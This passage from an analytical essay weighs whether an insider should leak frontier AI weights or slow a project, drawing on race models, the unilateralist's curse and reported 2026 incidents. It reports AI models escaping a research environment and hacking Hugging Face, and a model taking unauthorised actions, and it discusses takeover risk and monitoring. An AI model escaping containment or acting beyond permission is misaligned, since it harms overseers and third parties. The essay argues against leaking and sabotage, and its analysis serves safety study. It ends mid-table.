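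The government may have overreacted, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series. But the order was simple to reverse, so nobody had to settle whether it was justified before acting. If it was, the shutdown prevented misuse while Anthropic repaired the filter. Otherwise, users lost 19 days of service unnecessarily. A similar order would have had no effect on the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people had already downloaded.

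The shutdown had exceptions. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some organisations, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept Mythos Preview, the earlier version that Anthropic had given to roughly 200 testers. The European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. The terms of the order determined who kept the preview, and those who did were still using a service that Anthropic could end.

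The other incident was a failure to control access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One member worked for an outside contractor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's systems or affected its own.

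In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, the group gained access to the model but not a copy of it, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. Anthropic could close the accounts involved, which would leave the group with only the answers it had saved. But a developer that hosts a model can't cut off users it doesn't know about, and the group reportedly still had access when the story appeared. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a breach was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If Anthropic had sent those companies the weights, any of those people could have made the model permanently public.

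### What irreversibility costs

An irreversible act needs a stronger justification than a reversible one that looks equally promising, because the person who acts can't reverse it if they later learn it was a mistake.

Suppose an insider believes a leak has a 70% chance of doing good worth 100 units and a 30% chance of doing harm worth 200. Leaking now has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200, which is 10. That is positive, so an insider who considered nothing else would go ahead.

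Now suppose that waiting a month would reveal which of the two is true but reduce the benefit to 80. The insider would then leak and gain 80 if the news is good, and do nothing and lose nothing if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 80, or 56. Acting immediately would be worth 64 if the act had the same prospects but someone could stop it after only 20 units of harm.

| Choice | If it turns out well (70%) | If it turns out badly (30%) | Expected value |
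|---|---|---|---|
| Leak now | +100 | −200 | 10 |
| Wait a month, learn the truth, then decide | +80 | 0 | 56 |
| Do something reversible now | +100 | −20 | 64 |

Waiting is worth 46 units more than leaking at once. Economists call this difference option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Hosted access for outside experts is closer to the last row of the table, because a developer can end it as soon as trouble appears.

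The reply to this argument is that an insider who waits could realistically learn nothing or lose the chance to act. A company might restrict access to the weights, dismiss the insider or put the model to work before the month is over. If the month brings no new information, the leak is worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 200, or −4, so the insider should not leak the weights and has lost the 10 units that leaking at once was worth.

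If there is a probability *q* that the month will settle the question, waiting is worth 56*q*, which exceeds 10 whenever *q* is above about 18%. If the insider might also lose the ability to act, *q* has to be multiplied by the chance of keeping it, and waiting is better only if the product is above the same threshold. If the two chances are independent and each is 40%, the product is 16% and leaking now comes out slightly ahead, but if each is 50%, the product is 25% and waiting is better. So the reply works only if the insider is fairly sure that delay is useless, which will seldom be the case while testing is unfinished and there are colleagues or regulators the insider has not yet consulted.

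The case for leaking now is also sensitive to small errors in the insider's estimate. With these payoffs, a leak breaks even when the chance of a good result is two thirds. If the insider estimates 70% but the true chance is 65%, leaking now is worth −5, so it does harm on average. There is also a particular reason to expect whoever decides to leak to be overconfident.

### When any one of 200 people can act

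In the test case, 200 people have access to the weights. Suppose a leak would do more harm than good, and each person has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to leak them. The chance that at least one person does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when each member of a group can act alone. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, however sensible the average opinion is. This can happen even if all the members are unselfish and unbiased. In the paper's simplest model, each person's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, one person has about a 16% chance of mistaking the act for a good one, and a group of four has about an even chance of going ahead.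 For each person's chance of this mistake to be only 1%, the true value must be about 2.3 standard deviations below zero. In a group of 200, an average of 198 people would judge such a leak to be bad, but at least one person would probably still go ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is milder when people can undo the act, although undoing it may waste effort. Coworkers who disagree with an insider's leak of weights can't undo it.

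The 87% assumes that all 200 people judge separately. If they pool what they know, reach one joint decision and all abide by it, there is one chance of error instead of 200. The probability of a mistaken leak then falls to about 1%, and probably lower, since a pooled estimate should be better than one person's. Everyone in this group already has access to the model, so they can compare test results and fears without giving its abilities to anyone new.

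If discussion doesn't bring agreement, Bostrom and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote or, if a vote is impossible, acting only if one believes that most of the others would approve. A person who can't consult anyone can still consider what the evidence would look like if everyone else had decided against acting. In one version of the model, someone who is alone should act on any estimate above zero, while someone in a group of four should act only if the estimate is more than one standard deviation above zero. None of this helps if everyone has relied on the same faulty test, because then they will all be wrong.

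Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War, is a possible counterexample to the case against acting alone. Most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak, yet many people now think he was right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that acting alone has been beneficial more often than not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that more conformity could make things worse in a group that is already too deferential.

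Ellsberg's readers learned about a war but gained no weapon, so his example supports disclosing documents more than leaking weights. A closer parallel, also from Bostrom and colleagues, is *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff figured out how the hydrogen bomb worked and published their findings in 1979. They believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and judged that ending it was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb. The paper leaves open whether they were right. But a government that read the article still needed bomb material, factories and years of work, while someone who downloads a model's weights needs only the hardware to run it.

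### What fades and what may survive

The copies are permanent, but they give only a temporary advantage. When LLaMA leaked, it was the most powerful language model the public could download, but Meta replaced it with Llama 2 about four months later. In the test case, an open-weight equivalent appears after six months, and the leaked model loses most of its advantage.

Harm done during those six months remains after a better model comes out. Criminals who copied a hospital's patient records, for example, would still have them. The leaked model's advantage also fades only if other developers keep publishing weights. If governments restricted new open-weight releases soon after the leak, the leaked model might remain the strongest one available to the public for years. Strict controls, which an insider might hope to provoke with a leak, could therefore keep the leaked copy dangerous for longer.

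Some protections may survive in the weights. Refusal training is easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, using biology related to biological weapons as their example. They filtered the training text in two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which fewer than 10% did. A small language model then decided which flagged documents to remove, except in the strictest version, which removed them all. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

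The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, then tried to teach the filtered ones the missing material. The protection lasted through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier protections, added after training, had mostly failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

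This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who worries about leaks, but it has serious limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues also found that none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. Their models were more than 400 times smaller than the one in the test case, and nobody knows whether larger models need much stricter filtering. Casper and colleagues report that another team tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. They think the method works best when developers remove a whole field of science. It is less promising for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough retraining on enough data, so the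 realistic aim is to make this expensive.

Expense would stop some people and delay others, which could matter a good deal if a leaked model's advantage lasts only six months. But the developer has to filter the training text before training begins, so an insider who leaks a finished model can't add this protection.

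## How a leak changes the race between AI developers

After a leak, every developer has the leaked model, including the rivals its maker was trying to stay ahead of. The common view is that this speeds up the race. Followers get a model they would otherwise have had to train, the leader loses months of lead time that it could have spent on safety, and more organisations come close enough to the frontier to compete. There is also a serious argument that leaks slow the race. Companies and governments race because they expect to gain from being first, and being first is worth less if leaks keep wiping out leads.

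### Spending a lead on testing

The leader in the test case is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Suppose it had planned to pause work on its next model for two months while it tested the current one. Without a leak, it would finish testing still one month ahead.

The leak gives the rival only the finished model, which it can use as a better assistant for writing code and running experiments, and as a better model to distil. That might close anything from a few days of the gap to the whole three months.

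| Months the rival gains | Leader's remaining lead | Leader's position after two months of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 1 month ahead |
| 1 | 2 months | level |
| 2 | 1 month | 1 month behind |
| 3 | none | 2 months behind |

If the rival gains more than a month, the leader falls behind by testing as planned. It can still run the tests, and a company that cares more about safety than about its position might do so. It can also test while development continues, which takes less time but leaves less chance to act on the results. The insider wanted the company to be cautious, but the leak has made that harder in either case.

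Developers further back may gain more from a leak than the nearest rival. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats the time until someone obtains a substitute for a restricted model as random, with a constant rate λ. The chance of still lacking one after time *t* is e^(−λ*t*), so a release adds most for those with a low λ. Commey applies this to attackers and defenders, but it also works for developers. Without a leak, a rival with an expected wait of three months would have a 37% chance of still lacking an equivalent model after three months, while a developer with an expected wait of a year would have a 78% chance. A leak would therefore raise theslower developer's chance of having such a model at that point by about twice as much. But that developer can compete at the frontier only if it also has the chips and staff to train a successor, which most organisations able to run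 the model lack.

If the race does speed up, each generation of models is the newest for a shorter time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with the models at each level before stronger ones replace them.

### How the number of teams affects safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016), and researchers still use it. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at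 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It also loses *ε*/*n*, because it already had a one-in-*n* chance of winning and would now win with a less safe AI. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). Safety falls as *n* grows, since a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by taking risks.

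If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety is *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, or full safety if the lead is larger than *e*. At that level, the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to catch up. The following risks of disaster come from putting *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

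| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A leak could increase the risk of disaster in this model in several ways. It may add teams to the race. It lets rivals measure the leader's capability exactly, which usually raises the risk. Most directly, it shrinks Δ, the leader's capability lead. If that lead is proportional to the lead in months, and the rival in the test case makes up two of the three months, the leader's safety falls to a third of what it was. If safety falls from 60% to 20%, for example, the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 80%.

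More teams or more information can sometimes lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Adding teams can therefore help if capability counts for much more than risk-taking. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. At low enmity, the race can also be safer when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own.

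### Gan's estimate of the speed of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. Otherwise, the labs compete for commercial leadership, and a lab that arrives earlier has better odds. With Gan's numbers, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

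When the three labs race, they spend half their computing power on research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the share that is best for them as a group, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

The difference comes from how much another month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab accepts it. (For small values, cumulative hazard is nearly the same as the probability of catastrophe.) Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.0025. A racing lab requires about 0.083, which is 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 offsets receiving its gains later, 0.005 arises because the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and 0.075 offsets its worse odds of winning the prize.

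These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast of an 18-month race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

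The number of labs makes a large difference:

| Labs | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 14.6 months | 81% |

With each additional lab, every lab takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from. Adding a fourth or fifth lab doesn't change the result because research has already reached its limit of 95% of computing power. The table assumes that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may devote less of their computing power to research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

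All the labs in Gan's model have equal computing power. A leak provides no computing power, so it could add a lab only if a well-equipped organisation already had almost everything it needed except the model. If the test-case leak did increase the number of such labs from three to four, the period would shorten from 18 months to 14.6 and the risk would rise by six points.

Losing its lead matters much less to the leader in Gan's model than in the older one. Gan's labs start level, but applying the same contest formula to a lab three months ahead of two level rivals gives it a 39% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Whether the lab is ahead or level, arriving a month sooner improves its odds enough to add about 2.5% to its expected payoff, so losing the lead hardly changes its incentive to hurry. The models differ because a small lead decides the winner in the model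 of Armstrong and colleagues when capabilities are public, whereas a lab that arrives a few months late in Gan's model still has a good chance.

### When a leader might wait for its rival

A smaller gap could even slow the race under some conditions. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can switch at any moment to any speed from a complete stop to full speed. The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a constant speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' full speed. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm exceeds that level, and it would end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*.

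Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing from the threshold as a single rate. If this rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning at least one firm would do better by changing its behaviour. Between these limits, the firms may race or restrain themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

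When the firms restrain themselves, the follower develops at full speed, and the leader may pause until the follower catches up. Once they are level, both keep to the safety threshold. A leak would let the follower catch up sooner, so joint restraint could also start sooner. This is the best formal reason to doubt that leaks must speed up a race.

A leak that puts two firms level can slow the race only if both are already prepared to hold back. In one of the paper's examples, with a danger of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. The frontier also can't be too far above the safety threshold, because beyond a certain distance even evenly matched firms prefer to race. An insider frightened enough to leak a model probably thinks the frontier is far above that threshold. The paper's analysis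 also covers only two firms, while a leak could bring in others that can't be relied on to hold back.

### How people behave when they fall behind

Most evidence about AI races is theoretical, so an experiment with human players is useful even though its race is artificial. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants recruited online were matched in pairs, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Unsafe development moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, and it also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did.

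The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were tied. Only a winner who had chosen unsafe development could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe.

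The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were about as likely to choose unsafe development as those facing 60%, and a separate test of people's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was that people copied unsafe play. When players were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, their odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 83% higher if the rival had just chosen it.

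Players who were behind also tended to make more unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and each choice depended on everything that had happened before, so the patterns show associations, not causes.

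Even if the pattern is real, a leak should make followers less inclined to take risks, because they gain ground, and the leader more inclined to, because it loses its advantage. Closing a one-step gap would raise the leader's odds of an unsafe choice by about 34% and lower the follower's by about 26%, so the experiment gives no clear reason to expect more unsafe choices overall. But the leader is the developer most likely to reach dangerous capabilities first, and if it starts making unsafe choices, the tendency to copy unsafe play could lead its rivals to do the same.

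Each race had only two players, so the experiment can't show what happens when a leak adds competitors. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same kind of game in races of up to five. Among three to five players, unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern varied by model. Some models could repeat the rules but lost track of the state of the game, and presenting the same rules differently could change their choices. This is weak evidence about companies, but it is a reason not to assume that more teams always means more danger.

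### Would leaks make racing less worthwhile?

The argument that leaks discourage racing is clearest when leaks are routine. In *Against racing to AGI*, two sides decide whether to race for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Each gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race and 1 instead of 0 if it does.

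Suppose both sides know that any winning model will leak. The winner gains less, because it can't keep its advantage, and the loser suffers less, because it soon has the same model. Say each side gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if only one races, and 1 if both race. Then neither has a reason to race, because each does better by holding back, whether its rival holds back (3 instead of 2) or races (2 instead of 1). The paper also argues that a country may need a very long lead to dominate others, and that it can't build one if rival states keep stealing its weights. It reports that leading companies' security reaches only about level two or three on a five-level scale, and that stopping the most capable states requires level five.

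If this is right, weak security has a benefit that people who want to protect weights rarely mention. Better security could give each side more to gain by winning and more to fear from losing. But the argument depends on what developers expect before they decide how fast to go. A single leak destroys a lead that a developer has already built, and it discourages the next effort only if developers conclude that the next model will leak too.

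The same distinction matters for a company's revenue. The forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* assumes that customers pay for the difference in quality between a closed model and the best free one. If the free model is going to overtake a company's current product, the company gains less by training a better model. The post concludes that better open models reduce the incentive to race.

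In a leak, unlike in the post's example, the free model is only as good as the leader's current product. Suppose the leader's current model would earn 10 units over its commercial life, a rival's current model would earn 7, and a new model trained by either company would earn 16. Once the leader's current model is free, neither existing model earns anything and a new one earns 6.

| Company and situation | Keeps its current model | Trains the new model | Gain from training |
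|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, no leak | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Leader, current model leaks | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Leader, new model also leaks halfway through its life | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Rival, no leak | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| Rival, leader's current model leaks | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The leader's gain from training a new model is 6 with or without the leak. The leak takes away 10 units of revenue that could have paid for research, which might slow the leader down, but the leader can no longer earn anything without training a new model. Its gain halves only if it expects the new model to leak as well. The rival's gain falls from 9 to 6, which supports the case for leaking. But the rival can also use the leaked model to make its next one more cheaply, and if this saves it more than 3 units, it has a stronger reason to train that model than it had before the leak.

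In Gan's model, the prize goes to whoever leads at the end of the period, so the leak of one early model leaves nearly all of it to compete for. A much smaller prize would make the race safer. If it shrinks to a third of its original size and nothing else changes, racing labs spend 8.4% of their computing power on research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Making a head start half as decisive has almost the same effect and lengthens the period from 18 months to 29.4. The case for leaks would be strong if they could reliably do either of these things.

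To make up for a lost lead, the prize for winning would have to shrink. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to firms that promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Competition becomes less fierce because the winner and losers all benefit from the donations. If the firms value the donations as highly as their own profits, giving away two thirds reduces the effective enmity to a third.

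Safety in that model is the lead divided by enmity. If a leak cuts the lead from three months to one, enmity must also fall to a third of its previous level to keep the leader as careful as before. To lower enmity that much, a leak would have to spread about two thirds of the winner's final profits among everyone, and publishing one model that will be obsolete in months is very unlikely to do that. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology could reduce enmity by building trust, but they mean voluntary sharing, and a company that has lost its weights to an insider has little reason to trust its competitors more.

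Governments may respond differently from companies, because lost profits matter less to a state that wants AI for security. A government that had thought it was too far behind to compete might decide to fund an effort to catch up once its researchers could learn from a leaked frontier model.

### If every lab published its findings

Gan's most favourable result for openness assumes an ideal form of open source, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities. The labs then share one frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances every lab and raises the hazard they all share. Each lab therefore weighs the whole hazard against the benefit of speed, as it would under a common rule, and slows to the coordinated pace. A smaller prize could not slow the labs this much. If they kept separate frontiers and speed no longer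 affected the prize, they would spend 0.33% of their computing power on research, compared with 0.06% when they share everything.

Gan's analysis doesn't support a single leak, because a single leak doesn't meet the conditions. It releases one company's model but little of what that company learned in building it, while the other companies keep their work to themselves. Most importantly, the sharing stops immediately. A lab that makes a new discovery the day after the leak can keep it secret and pull ahead, so the race starts again from a more level position. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would get the leaked model without having to publish anything.

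Even broad access to a model doesn't always end a contest. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) examines how AI model releases affect software security, using a panel of AI judges to estimate the models' abilities. In its model, public release produces a Red Queen's race, in which everyone has to keep improving just to hold their position, and a temporary gap in capability leaves society better off. The paper studies a contest over software flaws, not one between AI developers, but it shows that giving everyone the same tool doesn't necessarily give them a reason to slow down.

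After a leak, companies would almost certainly tighten security as well. If this worked, later leads would last longer and a head start would be worth more, the opposite of what the case for leaking requires. In Gan's model, when a head start is twice as decisive, the labs spend as much as they can on research, the period shortens to 14.6 months and the chance of catastrophe reaches 81%. Better security would not necessarily raise the value of a head start that much, and stricter controls could slow research by making the models harder for staff to use. Still, one leak could easily leave developers expecting fewer leaks than before.

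Tighter security could also make voluntary restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh analyze a race in which a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model. The longer the progress stays hidden, the larger the lead the firm can build before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can therefore restrain themselves only if this hidden period is short enough. A leak shows everyone one internal model, but if companies become more secretive in response, everyone else may know less about the next one.

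### What remains uncertain

The most important unknown is how much time a rival would gain from the weights alone. In the test case, the leader could finish its tests and stay ahead if the rival gained two weeks, but not if it gained two months. The gain probably depends on how much of the work of AI research the leaked model can do. A model that speeds up its own developer's work would do the same for a rival with enough computing power, so leaking the models that insiders fear most carries the greatest risk of speeding up the race.

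It is also unclear how much a few months' lead affects who wins. This determines whether losing a lead directly reduces safety, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or hardly affects the leader's choices, as in Gan's. No one has observed a race of this kind from start to finish, and LLaMA was too far behind the frontier for its leak to provide much evidence.

Theory is unlikely to give a general answer to how a leak changes the race. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model a winner-takes-all race in which each developer decides how much of its work, if any, to publish. They show that determining whether a certain kind of stable outcome exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Small changes in who is competing and what they can gain may therefore matter a good deal.

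The opposing effects of a leak would also arrive at different times. Rivals could use the model within days or weeks, but a smaller prize would slow the race only after investors and managers came to expect more leaks and changed their plans. The leader would have to decide about its two months of testing before then. An insider who counts on leaks to discourage racing is therefore relying on people at several companies to keep leaking weights despite everything those companies do to prevent it.

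## Slowing a project compared with releasing its model

An insider who wants more time might try to slow the project instead of publishing its model. One way is open refusal, in which an employee declines to work on a model and says why. In a collective stoppage, many employees refuse together. Court action means asking a judge to halt or restrict the work. In covert sabotage, a trusted person secretly damages the project. A company can also delay a model by pausing its own work. Such pauses aren't disruption, but they provide the best evidence of what a delay achieves.

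Judged only by its effects, delay differs from a leak as follows:

| | Leaking the weights | Delaying the project |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on capability | More people have it | It arrives later |
| Projects affected | Every project that can use the weights | Usually one |
| Duration | Copies last indefinitely; their advantage lasts about six months in the test case | Days to months, minus any time the project makes up |
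| Who gains | Rivals, attackers, outside researchers, and defenders who had no access | Rivals, plus safety researchers and defenders if they use the time |
| Can a mistake be corrected? | No | Usually, though the lost time is gone |

Slowing a project and releasing its model both help rivals, but after a delay rivals still have to build the model themselves. If the delay turns out to be a mistake, the people who already had the model still have it and can resume work.

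This comparison does not justify sabotage, which can be less harmful than a leak and still be harmful. People who refuse openly can return to work, and a court can lift its order, but nobody can correct a saboteur's mistake unless they know about it. Secret damage can also corrupt the evidence that safety staff rely on. At a company whose models have already acted without permission, investigators might blame the model for what a person did, or trust a test that the sabotage had broken. Sabotage also has the same problem as a leak when any one of 200 people can act alone.

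### OpenAI's pause in summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the attack, might have hacking ability that counts as critical under the company's safety framework.

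OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company responded to the hack. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

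OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems more strictly and to extend its monitoring. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, while much of the other work on Astra waited. It says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

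This is a company's account of its own conduct, and it doesn't measure how much the pause improved safety. It does show that management can use an authorised delay to stop the dangerous work while continuing the safety work, an advantage over a strike or a court order, which might stop both.

OpenAI's pause didn't bind any other company. OpenAI announced it days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a pause too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Both companies slowed some work that summer, apparently without an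 agreement to do so.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

A two-week pause is short compared with what some researchers think they need. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes five situations with progressively less political will to spend time on safety. For each, he estimates the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend seize control from people. The estimates range from 7% to 75%, and the figures in between come from a table in a critique by Charbel Raphael.

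| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or effort for safety | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead of 2 to 9 months | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of computing power | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | 75% |

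The leader in the test case is three months ahead and could follow Plan C. If a leak cut its lead to one month, it would have less time than the plan assumes, even if management were willing to use the whole month.

The largest drop in the table, from 75% to 45%, comes from having a small team working on the problem, without any agreed delay. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most. A safety-motivated insider may already belong to such a team, or could join one. Someone who leaks weights or sabotages a project will probably lose that position and may make management less willing to trust their remaining colleagues.

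The table's risk estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the plans differ in more than time. A government that could secure three years for safety would probably also be better at using them, so the table can't show how much an extra month is worth. The estimates may also be too low. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has a supplement on how a responsible company should use a lead of 1 to 12 months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows the supplement's recommendations. Charbel Raphael objects to Plan B on the grounds that the United States can't take one to three years for safety if China keeps advancing.

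### What a month of learning is worth

Gan's model calculates how much each month of safety learning reduces later hazard. It includes state hazard, which comes from having an AI model of a given capability in use, and step hazard, which comes from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan multiplies both by e^(−*S*), where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. That stock grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of learning multiplies all later hazard by about 0.92. The factor is about 0.77 for three months and about 0.36 for a year.

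At full speed, the labs in Gan's model accumulate a hazard of 1.39, which corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe described earlier. If they all pause for three months at the very start, the factor of 0.77 reduces this to 1.07. The existing model stays in use during the pause but adds only about 0.006 to the hazard at that stage, so the chance of catastrophe falls to about 66%.

The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan chose the 0.086 so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where it applies to a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan also assumes that the figure can be applied to a pause.

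Time spent with a dangerous model also adds exposure, because, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, a model already past the point where people can handle it safely remains a risk while development is paused. In their theoretical model, if safety advances at half the speed of unrestrained development, a company one month's work past that point has to wait two months for safety to catch up, and the risk continues throughout.

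In Gan's model, exposure adds much more risk later on. The same three-month pause around month 15, when capability is halfway through the period, removes about 0.24 of future hazard but adds 0.14 of exposure, so the risk falls only to 72%. A pause in roughly the last two months would increase the risk. A company could avoid much of this exposure by taking the model out of use as well as stopping its successor.

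The AI Futures Project thinks delay is worth more late than early, because stronger AI systems can do much of the safety research. Gan's calculation leaves this benefit out because it assumes a constant rate of learning. If the AI Futures Project is right, an insider who forces an early delay may be using up time that would be more valuable later. In Gan's model, a delay with no useful safety work only adds exposure, which makes things worse.

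### How delay loses its value

The figure of 66% assumes that all three labs pause and that their computing power stops growing in the meantime. Changing these assumptions in Gan's formulas has a large effect on the result:

| Three-month pause at the start of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
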